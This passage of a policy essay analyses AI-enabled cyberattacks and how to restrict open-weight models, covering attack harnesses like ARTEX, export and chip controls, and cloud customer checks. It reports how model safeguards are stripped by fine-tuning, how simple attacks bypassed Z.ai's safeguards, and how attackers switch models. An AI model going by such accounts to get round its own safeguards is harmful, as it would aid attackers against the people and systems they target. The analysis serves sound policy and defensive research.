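Supporters of restriction can reasonably respond to these cases by arguing that an open-weight model may need an elaborate harness to do what a restricted model does with a simple one. Most attackers lack the skill to build such a harness, so a restriction still limits the typical attacker even if experts can get round it.

Riegler and colleagues discuss this argument as an objection to their own view. Their experiment gives it some support, because the pipeline their small model depended on took months of work. They accept that expertise limits the median attacker, but reply that the policy is aimed at state-aligned groups, organised criminals and other persistent attackers, who can build what they need. They add that once somebody publishes a harness, everyone else can use it.

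The second reply has held up well. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, at least three separate ARTEX campaigns became public in October:

- **Vapor Panda:** the espionage campaign against more than 200 organisations.
- **Storm-0940:** a second China-aligned group, which Microsoft says compromised ConnectWise's cloud backup service. In several cases it took under three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access.
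- **South Korean finance:** attacks that CrowdStrike thinks were probably the work of one person in China. CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations* says the attacker took data from the victims.

Google has also seen extortion crews use ARTEX since late August. The developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies and a commercial edition still circulate. Judging by its documentation, ARTEX works with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and with any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface. An attacker who loses access to one model can therefore switch to another and keep using ARTEX.

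ARTEX is not the only open-source harness available to attackers. Help Net Security reports that Chinese-speaking attackers used another, CyberStrikeAI, in a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. They broke in manually and then installed the agent, which helped them gain control of administrator accounts in three to four days. Kaspersky, which investigated the campaign, did not attribute it to a known group.

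Riegler and colleagues' first reply is weaker. They give no evidence that powerful attackers always have a harness, and Vapor Panda's use of a public one suggests that even a state-linked group can benefit from other people's work. They also describe the policy's targets too narrowly. Their description fits the American directive better than developers' own thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum found mostly concern low-skilled attackers, the group that the expertise barrier limits most.

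Anthropic's data on banned accounts suggest that this barrier is falling. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse over a year. They scored each account's risk from the user's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation.

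Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the score measures how worrying an account looks, not whether its attacks succeeded. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. If the most skilled attackers avoid being caught, the sample would understate how much skill matters.

A group of Chinese-speaking operators is a harder test of the expertise argument, because they were looking for new flaws. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates studying computing in Hunan. The group used generally available Claude models and an automated harness to find more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month. In their own lab, they also tested several new flaws in a security product. They weren't beginners, since one had interned at a security company, but they had far fewer resources than an intelligence service.

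The expertise argument has therefore largely failed for ordinary intrusions, because attackers can download a harness and reuse known methods. It still applies to new exploits against well-maintained software. Few novices could repeat Epoch AI's costly work against Firefox today, but a published harness of the same quality would make doing so much easier.

### What investigators don't see

Most of the detailed cases above involve Claude, but this doesn't show that attackers prefer it, because providers can report the misuse they see on hosted models, while nobody monitors an open-weight model that runs privately. Ding and Anderson report that hackers like open-weight models partly because they can run them locally and change the settings.

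The size of the resulting bias depends on how often each kind of misuse comes to light:

recorded hosted ÷ recorded local = (actual hosted ÷ actual local) × (hosted detection rate ÷ local detection rate)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers run 100 campaigns on hosted models and 100 on local ones. If providers detect 40% of the hosted campaigns and investigators identify the model in 5% of the local ones, the public record will contain 40 hosted cases and five local ones, even though the two are equally common.

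Now suppose that a new restriction pushes half of the hosted campaigns onto local models. The record will then contain 20 hosted cases and seven or eight local ones. A provider could easily mistake this fall of almost 40% in recorded misuse for success, even though attackers are running just as many campaigns.

Investigators can find local use of a model if they recover an attacker's files, but that usually requires the attacker to be careless. All four groups in the WIRED article had left their AI infrastructure open on the web. Vapor Panda's controller occasionally exposed its tools and transcripts, and the novice in Addis Ababa left his CV beside his attack files. A careful group using an open-weight model might not appear in any report, so the public record probably overstates how careless AI-assisted attackers are.

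Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its published cases are its most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. These cases show what some attackers can do, but not how often attackers do it.

Security companies can observe attacks made with any model, because their software runs on victims' machines. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that activity by attackers using AI rose 89% in 2025. But this software records commands, not which model wrote them, so analysts often have to infer that AI was involved. Even with transcripts from Vapor Panda's controller, CrowdStrike could not identify the second model.

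### Forecasts and the disclosures of October 2026

In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint call to action, warning that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". Uren takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep offensive AI from malicious users. He agrees, and wants governments to put more effort into strengthening their systems than into restricting models.

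The quoted warning does not show that the alliance had given up on access controls. An agency can tell organisations to prepare and still think a delay is useful, and at least one member, the American government, was restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that same week.

Uren thought that open-weight models at that point sped up the work of experts but could not run a whole campaign unaided. The Vapor Panda case fits this description, because a human operator steered agents that ran mostly on DeepSeek.

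Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, went further in the autumn, arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought security incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. His evidence was that he saw little public sign of greater harm more than a month after Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, which he considered equally capable.

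Lambert presented this as a test of other people's predictions. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had warned more cautiously that the consequences could be severe if such capabilities spread.

A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, including PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that incident responders were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions. Lambert considers the Binance incident a poor indicator of wider harm because cryptocurrency exchanges were often hacked before AI.

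AI probably contributed to the wave, but how much is uncertain. Defenders were certainly using it to find many flaws, and every flaw they report adds to the count. According to CyberScoop reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA, CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October. The increase is large, but one company's count also depends on what its analysts are looking for.

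Neither figure shows whether an open-weight model found PHP2Shell or the GitLab flaw. A rise in disclosures can also mean that defence is working, because most users can't fix a flaw until it is known. CrowdStrike judged on 23 October that the difficulty of weaponising PHP2Shell would probably prevent immediate widespread exploitation.

On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it. He conceded that he should have defined "fine", and that the word might understate an expensive and turbulent change in how companies manage software. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted instability but not catastrophe. He still sees evidence only that technology companies have to work much harder, not that public infrastructure is failing.

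Lambert's revised position is more reasonable, but GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what would have happened in April, because by August Glasswing's launch partners had been fixing flaws for four months. If little harm followed GLM-5.3's release, that could be because Mythos Preview was never as dangerous as people feared or because the restriction gave defenders the time they needed, and his evidence can't show which.

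A month was also a short time to look for harm. Attackers need time to build a model into their operations, and Vapor Panda began using ARTEX only in mid-October. Public evidence of harm takes even longer to appear, especially when the attackers run the model privately.

If attacks using open-weight models closed hospitals or cut off power, that would count against even Lambert's revised claim. Investigators would have to identify the model, though, which may be impossible unless the attackers again leave their files exposed.

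## Restricting open-weight models before and at release

Axios reported that, before publishing GLM-5.3's weights in late August, Z.ai acknowledged it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model afterwards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A developer therefore has to take any measures against misuse before releasing the weights.

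Licence terms offer little protection after a model's release. The Chinese military allegedly used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited it, according to Özcan and colleagues. Trained refusals don't last either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that AISI found people could remove them in minutes, and that users can weaken them by accident when they adapt a model.

Hosted models can have the same weakness. In 2024, researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20, using a service that let OpenAI's customers train the model further. But OpenAI can inspect what customers send to such a service, or close it, and nobody has that control over a downloaded copy. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, by the Brazilian government adviser Vinicius Santana Gomes, therefore goes too far in concluding that restricting open weights leaves the more basic problem untouched.

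### Testing the version an attacker would make

Attackers can modify a model once it is published, so a developer learns little from testing only the version it plans to publish. In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version it could, using a method described in its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. For cybersecurity, researchers trained gpt-oss further on security puzzles and let it write and run code. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web.

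The versions of gpt-oss tuned for misuse did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

The comparison with o3 tests whether the model is dangerous in itself, while the comparison with open models tests whether it adds to what attackers already have. The comparison with open models is reasonable for a single release but can mislead over a series. In a hypothetical example, if each of ten releases raised the best open model's score by three points, no single release would look important, but attackers would end up with a model that scored 30 points higher than the one they started with. A fixed danger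 level guards against this, provided the developer doesn't change it.

Testing prevents harm only if the developer is willing to withhold the model when the result is bad. It also takes computing and expert time, and it leaves the developer with a dangerous version to keep secure. Attackers can keep improving their training methods and harnesses for years after the test ends.

Anthropic later ran a similar test on GLM-5.3, but only after the weights were public, too late to affect the release. According to Kumari, its researchers altered a copy of the model so that it refused less but still performed most of its normal tasks. They didn't try to make it more skilled, so the test was milder than OpenAI's. Press accounts of Z.ai's own preparations mention security checks and stronger safeguards, but not a version tuned for misuse.

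### Leaving out the skill

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not remove its ability to fulfill them. If a developer instead filters dangerous material out of the training data, the model may never acquire that ability, and an attacker who removes the refusals gains much less.

Filtering training data suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can leave out specialised papers on dangerous pathogens, and a programmer who uses the model will probably never notice. But a model that can repair the image flaw in the browser has to understand how the program uses memory and which inputs make it fail, and an attacker needs the same knowledge. Filtering out everything useful for finding flaws would also make the model bad at programming, which is what many customers want it for. Leaving out only malware and worked examples of exploits would do less damage to the model's programming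 ability, but it would hinder exploiting flaws more than finding them.

Attackers can also restore a model's cyber skill more easily than its biological skill. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so the model can relearn by trial and error, whereas checking a biological procedure may take a laboratory. In both fields, a harness can supply documents excluded from the training data.

Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's skill at building exploits grew more than the company had intended. Z.ai said that the model's cyber capabilities had advanced faster than expected, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). This is good evidence that training a model to find flaws also teaches it to exploit them. It is weaker evidence that training on ordinary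 coding does the same, because Z.ai deliberately added security tasks, which another developer could leave out.

Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training balances cost and effectiveness well. He added that no current method eliminates the risk.

Tencent has tried to reduce offensive cyber skill in Hy4, and Moonshot has tried the same in Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the reduction lasts, it should stop attackers who download the model and use it unmodified. It may also make the model less useful to defenders.

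The value of reducing Hy4's security skill depends on how long the reduction lasts, which OpenAI's method could help measure. Testers could train the model on security tasks and record how much skill returns and what the training costs. The reduction would stop only casual users if a few hundred dollars of training reversed it, but most criminals would have to find other means if that took millions.

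### GLM-5.3's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks, saying it would use the time to test the model further and strengthen safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, and KrASIA reports that the most sensitive cyber functions were at first open only to partners and verified users. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity, including some in the Linux kernel.

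During a delay, attackers cannot get private copies of the model. After it ends, users are still protected from exploits for any flaw they have already patched. Two weeks may be enough for a Windows fix ready on the first day, but it is far too short for most volunteer-run software. Given how slowly maintainers dealt with Anthropic's early reports, many of the flaws that Z.ai's partners reported in August were probably still unfixed when the weights came out.

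The delay cost Z.ai little, because it could sell access to the hosted model in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the delay also did not cover the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, whose weights Z.ai released while those of the main model were still pending. Anthropic's researchers later used Flash for their $20.40 Chrome exploit.

Once the main weights were public, Z.ai's tiers of access applied only to its own service. Özcan and colleagues propose a more lasting kind of tiered release, in which a developer opens a model further only after showing that it can control the risks. Some models might then stay with a limited group indefinitely. This would keep the weights from most attackers, but also from independent researchers and small companies. Anyone who receives a copy could leak it. If partners instead use the model on the developer's servers, they have no copy to leak,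 but they can't run the model privately.

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass Z.ai's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai. The contrast also partly reflects the difference between hosted and open-weight models, because a hosted Claude model can have classifiers that run outside the model.

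Better refusals would have slowed down people who use the model as published, but would have done much less against someone with a modified copy. Such copies are common. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a label for models altered to stop refusing, though many may be variants of the same few models. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, which sells protection against such problems, told CBS that every open-weight model has a version of this kind. A novice may therefore be able to download a modified copy instead of having to remove the safeguards.

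### China's draft and its developers' response

A developer can also publish weaker models and keep its strongest one on its own servers. OpenAI did this in 2025, when gpt-oss trailed its closed models, and Alibaba did it in November 2026 with its newest Qwen flagship. Users then can't run the strongest model privately or strip out its safeguards. This also affects those with good reasons to run it themselves, such as a company analysing stolen credentials after a break-in. The developer may lose some of the popularity it gained from free downloads, though it can earn more from hosting. The smaller model must also be weak enough to be safe, and GLM-5.3-Flash apparently was not.

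China's government may soon make this choice more common. The Commerce Ministry's draft of 16 October would ban the export of 14 technologies and require licences for 26 more. Ding and Anderson say the banned items include AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The table, based on reports in EconoTimes and The Straits Times, shows how the draft would treat the main ways AI technology leaves the country.

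| What leaves China | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| AI technology for generating or altering malicious code | Export banned |
| AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities | Licence required |
| Weights and private technology of the leading models | Licence required, but automatic licensing possible for open-source technology |
| A leading model run on the Chinese provider's own servers abroad | Counts as an export, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
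| Use of a model in China through an app, a website or a programming interface | Not an export |
| Technology that is already public | Not covered |

This is roughly the opposite of the American order of June, which covered hosted models but not open weights. A foreign attacker could still try to use a leading Chinese model through its provider's service, but the provider could monitor the requests. Restricting open weights therefore seems better for containing misuse than restricting hosted models.

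The thresholds for "leading" are less well chosen. ChinaTalk reports that a model would need a licence if it exceeded any one of three:

- at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on some measure, such as overall performance, usage or safety

No Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, well below the second threshold. Z.ai had made it much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 without making it larger, so size would have been a poor warning of its hacking ability. The third threshold might have covered GLM-5.3, but the draft doesn't name a ranking body, and rankings often disagree. If it didn't, only the separate entries for cyber tools could have applied.

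The exemption for technology that is already public also gives developers a reason to rush out their largest models before the rule becomes final, as ChinaTalk notes. A rule meant to limit misuse could therefore speed up the release of models whose copies it cannot control.

The draft is not yet law. Public comments were due by 15 November, and Ding and Anderson still described the draft as a proposal on 17 November. Meanwhile, the registration form that exporters must fill in has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to publishing weights. The ministry calls the revision routine, but Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant at Ankura China Advisors, told The Straits Times that it was "more than routine maintenance".

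The Chinese government has slowed model releases before. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that Chinese companies held models back for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. Those rules became a system of pre-release tests, mostly for political and social content. Regulators could add cyber tests to this system more easily than they could build a new one.

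Ding and Anderson present the changes at Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot as following the government's draft proposal. The timing fits, but it is hard to tell how much the draft influenced the companies. Z.ai had delayed releasing its weights two months earlier, without the draft. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to keep its flagship closed. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities would become strong enough to do real harm, so Tencent may have acted partly out of its own concern.

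### The dispute over open weights

The more than 70 companies that signed the July letter accepted that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks". They argued against banning the models because defenders need tools as capable as the attackers'. They also said openness lets more people find and fix flaws. Z.ai defended GLM-5.3 in similar terms, saying the world needed "an open shield".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter a few days later. He disagreed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and thought the opposite "at least as likely". The evidence so far favours him. Outside researchers can learn more from a model whose weights they can study, but a safeguard for an open-weight model has to keep working after an attacker has changed the model, and AISI has found current methods of preventing such changes inadequate. The companies have the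 better evidence on access for defenders, from Hugging Face's investigation of its July break-in.

The FRONTIER Act, an American bill, would create an emergency power to shut models down and require licenses only from developers with very large revenue and AI spending. Some critics still saw it as an attack on open source. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi replied that a law can't both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic cyber threats. That is right if dealing with the threats means preventing access to dangerous models. But a law that allows open publication could still reduce the damage in other ways, such as by paying maintainers to fix flaws.

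Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert thought the lack of visible harm in the weeks after the model's release also weakened the case for banning open models. Özcan and colleagues had warned a year earlier against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. The lack of visible harm should count as some evidence, since an immediate disaster would have shown up, but only weak evidence, because private use is so hard to trace.

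Santana Gomes makes the strongest argument that restrictions can backfire. He says that if governments restrict access without providing a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal channels, smuggled hardware and foreign providers, which are harder for authorities to monitor. He also worries about poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that advanced AI needs, so a downloadable model may be the only capable one that a country can run itself.

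His evidence shows that people get round restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had forbidden. But these examples concern chips and workplace AI tools, and neither shows what happens when a developer withholds a model's weights.

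Displacement also works differently for attackers than for ordinary users. A hospital that can't download a good model may send patient data to a foreign service instead, which could well be worse. But providers can't see an attacker who runs a private copy. If withholding weights pushes that attacker onto a hosted model, the provider has a chance to notice. The displacement argument is more convincing against restrictions on hosted models, which can drive attackers to private copies.

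Santana Gomes still sees a role for governments. He thinks subsidised, supervised cloud access would keep more users where someone can audit them, and he prefers open weights combined with controls built into the hardware. Subsidised access would address much of the concern about poorer countries, though users would still depend on whoever ran the service.

### Is restraint useless if others release?

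Many critics of restriction assume that one company or country achieves nothing by holding back a model if others go on publishing theirs. The essay at Lawfare that calls the battle unwinnable seems to rest on this idea. It is easier to test when written out. If cᵢ is the capability of the best model that developer i has published, then:

best open capability = max(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Withholding a model changes this maximum only if the model would have been the best one available. The critics are right about developers that have fallen behind. A company whose model is weaker than GLM-5.3 at every part of an attack now prevents almost nothing by keeping it private.

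They are wrong about the leading model, at least for a while. GLM-5.3 was clearly the best open model for cyber work when Z.ai published it. A month later, the other open models in Anthropic's internal exploit test still scored zero. If Z.ai had kept the weights private, attackers who wanted to run their own model would probably have lacked that capability for at least a month. The wait could have been longer, given the restraint that Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba showed next.

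Such a delay would have widened the gap between open and closed models, which AISI estimates is already four to seven months. But the leader's restraint delays access only until a second developer publishes an equally good model, and the leader may lose customers to that developer. Özcan and colleagues point out that no common standard stops one company from publishing what another considers too dangerous.

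The effect of restraint therefore depends heavily on how many developers hold back together. Suppose five developers can each build a dangerous model, and each independently has a 50% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes is 97%. If one developer abstains, the chance falls only to 94%, which seems to support the critics. If a government stops four of the five from publishing, it falls to 50%.

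These numbers are invented, but China is closer to the last case than most countries, because Chinese companies have released many of the strongest open-weight models. A Chinese rule would still not bind OpenAI, Meta or Google, which also publish open models. How much it would restrain Chinese developers depends on the licences. If the ministry grants them automatically to open-source releases, each developer will still make the decision largely on its own.

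## Controls on hosts, tools and the builders of harnesses

An attacker using a model with published weights still needs a machine to run it on, security tools to connect it to and a harness around it. Other people often supply these, so governments could regulate the suppliers as well as the model's developer. The effect would depend on what each supplier can see and how easily an attacker can manage without them.

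### Running a leading open-weight model

The minimum hardware for running a model depends on how much memory it needs. GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte each, or 377 gigabytes at half a byte, with some loss of accuracy. One server with eight Nvidia H200 processors has about 1,130 gigabytes, which is enough. At an assumed rent of $3 per processor-hour, the server would cost $24 an hour, or $576 a day. Few novices would pay that for long, but a criminal group that demands over a million dollars after a theft could easily afford it. Smaller models need much less hardware. The Chrome exploit that GLM-5.3-Flash built in eight hours cost about $2.55 an hour, less than the assumed rent for one processor.

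An attacker can buy the hardware to run a model, rent processors from a cloud company, or pay an inference provider, which runs the model on its own servers and charges for the answers. Many ordinary users seem to prefer the last option. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models, many of which anyone can download, handled about 61% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Happe and colleagues put the Chinese share at just over 35% in May, so the figure either changes quickly or depends on the counting method.

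De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, notes that a provider's controls lapse once users run a model themselves. An inference provider, however, runs the model for its customers and receives every request, so it can add classifiers and ban accounts just as the developer of a closed model can. These controls could be a real obstacle for a novice who has no server and doesn't know how to set one up.

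A cloud company that only rents out processors sees much less. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes how such a company could use information it mostly already has to tell whether a customer is training or running a model, and how much computing the work takes. That would not reveal what the model is doing. If Hugging Face had rented processors to analyse its July break-in, its use of them would have looked to the cloud company much like an attacker's.

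### What customer checks would add

American plans for identity checks on cloud customers go back at least to a 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended such checks for another purpose, so the US government could see who was developing the most advanced models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to serve both purposes, but it never took effect. It would have made American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify foreign customers' identities and keep records, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm Baker Botts adds that the government would also have learned when foreigners used these services to train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

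The reporting duty would have missed an attacker who downloads a finished model, because running a model takes far less computing than training one. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Provos's investigations with GLM 5.1 averaged 27 million tokens, which would take GLM-5.3 about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations even if it used all its parameters for every token. The training threshold in both the Biden administration's model-weight controls and China's draft is 10²⁶ operations, about 2.5 million times higher. A threshold low enough to catch one search for flaws would also catch a huge number of ordinary customers.

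Identity checks could still help after an attack. If investigators find the server an attacker used, the host's records may show who paid for it. A customer who has lost an account also needs another identity to open a new one. The checks would be more useful at inference providers, which can link an identity to a history of requests.

An attacker can avoid the checks by using a stolen account, as the hacktivist in Anthropic's report did with API keys, or by choosing a host in a country without such rules. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* notes that anyone with the model file can run it in any capable data centre. The same problem has already weakened chip controls. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for organisations that can't import restricted chips. Congress was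 then considering a bill to bring some of this access under export control, which would require stricter customer checks. Malaysia, a major data centre location, is considering a law to monitor how data centres use advanced chips, according to Eurasia Review's *The Nvidia Affair*.

The US government has reportedly considered a blunter measure. A Lawfare essay describes a possible executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The order could easily make attacks harder to contain. American inference providers would probably stop offering the models, and attackers would move to foreign hosts or their own machines, where American investigators would have more trouble getting records. A hospital that relied on an American provider to run GLM-5.3 would also lose access to the model.

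### Controls built into chips

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Santana Gomes wants to move control from the model to the processor. One design he discusses, called FlexHEG, encloses an AI chip in tamper-resistant housing with a second processor that checks whether the chip's work follows set rules. It could prove, for instance, without revealing the data, that a training run stayed below a certain size. Related designs give the chip an operating licence that it can verify offline. If the owner doesn't renew the licence, the chip slows down or stops.

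Controlling chips is tempting because they are physical objects that governments can count and withhold, and very few companies make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of these, and TSMC manufactures them. A rule adopted by both companies would apply to new chips wherever they ended up, including smuggled ones, if the chips' tamper protection held.

Santana Gomes proposes three rules to begin with:

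- chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size
- the most capable models run only on approved machines, which prevents unauthorised copies
- chips report at regular intervals that they comply, and lose some capability if they don't

These rules would do little against an attacker using GLM-5.3. Training records don't cover someone who only runs a model, and a ban on unauthorised copies doesn't obviously apply to a model that anyone may copy. Santana Gomes himself says the rules would provide visibility without limiting what people build or how they deploy it. For large-scale misuse, including cyberattacks, he also suggests capping the computing that unverified work can use. But measuring how much work a chip does is far easier than detecting whether that work is an attack, so the cap would have the same problem as a reporting threshold for cloud companies.

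Existing chips will also keep working for years. Santana Gomes replies that a control need only cover new production, as when countries phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. This reply works for training, since the next leading model will probably need the newest chips, but not for attackers, who can run a published model on old ones.

The hardware requirement also keeps falling. According to Stanford's AI Index, the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Epoch AI found that prices for a fixed level of performance fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. A 40-fold fall is about typical for tasks of middling difficulty. If the computing for Epoch AI's Firefox attacks became cheaper at that rate, the cost per version would drop from $1,000 to $25 in a year. Chatham House's *AI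 export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that more efficient models can run on a wider variety of devices.

Khawam's advice to look for the right chokepoint is therefore a reason to use chip controls to monitor or slow the training of future models. They are much less suited to stopping people from running models that are already public.

### Exploit code and tools that both sides use

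Defenders and attackers have shared tools for decades. Security teams use Metasploit, a free collection of exploits first released in 2003, to check whether known exploits work against their own machines, and attackers can use it to break into other people's. Happe and colleagues argue that Metasploit gave far more people access to exploits but was limited because it contained a fixed set of them and a person chose each target. An AI agent can write exploits that are not in any catalogue.

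The law generally permits such tools. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty with about 80 member states, requires members to criminalise making, selling, obtaining or distributing a program designed or adapted primarily for offences such as illegal access. This applies only if the person acts without right and intends someone to commit such an offence with the program. Possessing the program with that intent is also a crime. The article expressly exempts authorised testing and protection of computer systems.

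Under this test, a harness published for security professionals is probably legal even if criminals later use it. Prosecutors would have to prove what the author intended, which is hard when the documentation talks about authorised testing. Germany's version of the offence alarmed security researchers when it took effect in 2007, but two years later the constitutional court held that a program is not illegal merely because it is suitable for hacking. Article 6 fits openly criminal products better. De Gregorio mentions Xanthorox AI, a system built for offensive operations and offered on darknet forums in early 2025.

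Members can opt out of most of Article 6, but not out of the ban on selling or distributing passwords and access codes for use in these crimes. That ban seems to cover stolen API keys for hosted models, which attackers use to get around access restrictions.

States can also punish attacks instead of restricting tools. The American executive order of 2 June 2026 told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security*. Prosecution puts no burden on defenders, but it does little to deter state hackers or criminals whose own governments won't extradite them.

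Code repositories have adopted a similar distinction. In March 2021, GitHub removed a researcher's exploit for flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software while many servers were still unpatched. Researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub's revised rules, published that June, explicitly allow exploit code and dual-use tools but prohibit using the site to directly support an ongoing attack that causes harm, in which case GitHub may restrict access to the code. A repository can remove code quickly, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded. Copies of ARTEX also remained in circulation after its withdrawal in October.

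The history of Cobalt Strike shows how vetting fails and how legal action can work afterwards. This commercial program imitates an intruder already inside a network so that companies can test their defences. Its maker, now called Fortra, screens customers, but criminals spread cracked copies. In 2023, Microsoft linked ransomware that used these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations. Microsoft, Fortra and a healthcare security group then obtained an American court order against the servers behind the attacks.

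In June 2024, police forces working with Europol gave hosting companies 690 internet addresses linked to unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike, and 593 were offline within a week. Fortra, which sells the tool, said in 2025 that sightings of unauthorised copies had fallen by 80% over two years. Fortra has a product to protect, and some attackers had switched to alternatives such as Sliver, which is free. But the decline suggests that hosts can hinder an attack tool by shutting down its control servers, even when nobody can recall the tool. Investigators could do the same with servers that run ARTEX, without taking harnesses away from defenders.

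### Who should assess a harness?

Riegler and colleagues propose a different kind of control, a duty to measure what a system can do, which would fall on whoever controls the system, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. If a pipeline finds nine flaws in a program, but its model alone doesn't crash the program on any of them, the developer's test of the model is a poor measure of what the pipeline can do. The builder of the harness chose its parts and can test them together, whereas the model's developer can't anticipate every harness.

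They acknowledge that this also supports access restrictions. A developer who can't tell how much others will get out of a model has a good reason to limit who may use it.

The proposed duty is meant to give officials accurate figures when they decide whether to restrict, buy or certify a system. It would bind evaluators, companies that integrate models into products, and testers who advise buyers. Riegler and colleagues don't claim it would stop criminals, who would ignore it. De Gregorio wants regulators to control specific dangerous capabilities, such as reliably building exploits for critical flaws, instead of whole models. That would require the same kind of measurement.

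### Harness builders in EU law

Riegler and colleagues argue that European law already ties responsibility to control but does not clearly cover someone who only builds a harness. They are largely right, although some of their reasons are stronger than others.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure, but not finding or exploiting software flaws. Article 25 therefore wouldn't normally cover a hacking harness, however much it adds to the model.

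That seems a bigger obstacle than two that Riegler and colleagues emphasise. They suggest that a harness used only inside a company may not count as "put into service", but the Act's definition includes systems that a developer supplies for its own use. They also question whether there is a high-risk system for the builder to modify, but a change of purpose can make an ordinary system high-risk. A builder could well be a provider under the Act already, but of a kind of system that carries few duties. The Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research and most free and open-source systems that aren't high-risk.

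A second route is the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat someone who modifies such a model as its provider if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Building a harness involves no training, so it can never reach the threshold. Santana Gomes points out that removing a model's refusals also takes too little compute to reach it. The threshold works for identifying people who have nearly built a new model, but it is a poor way to find people who have made an existing one more dangerous.

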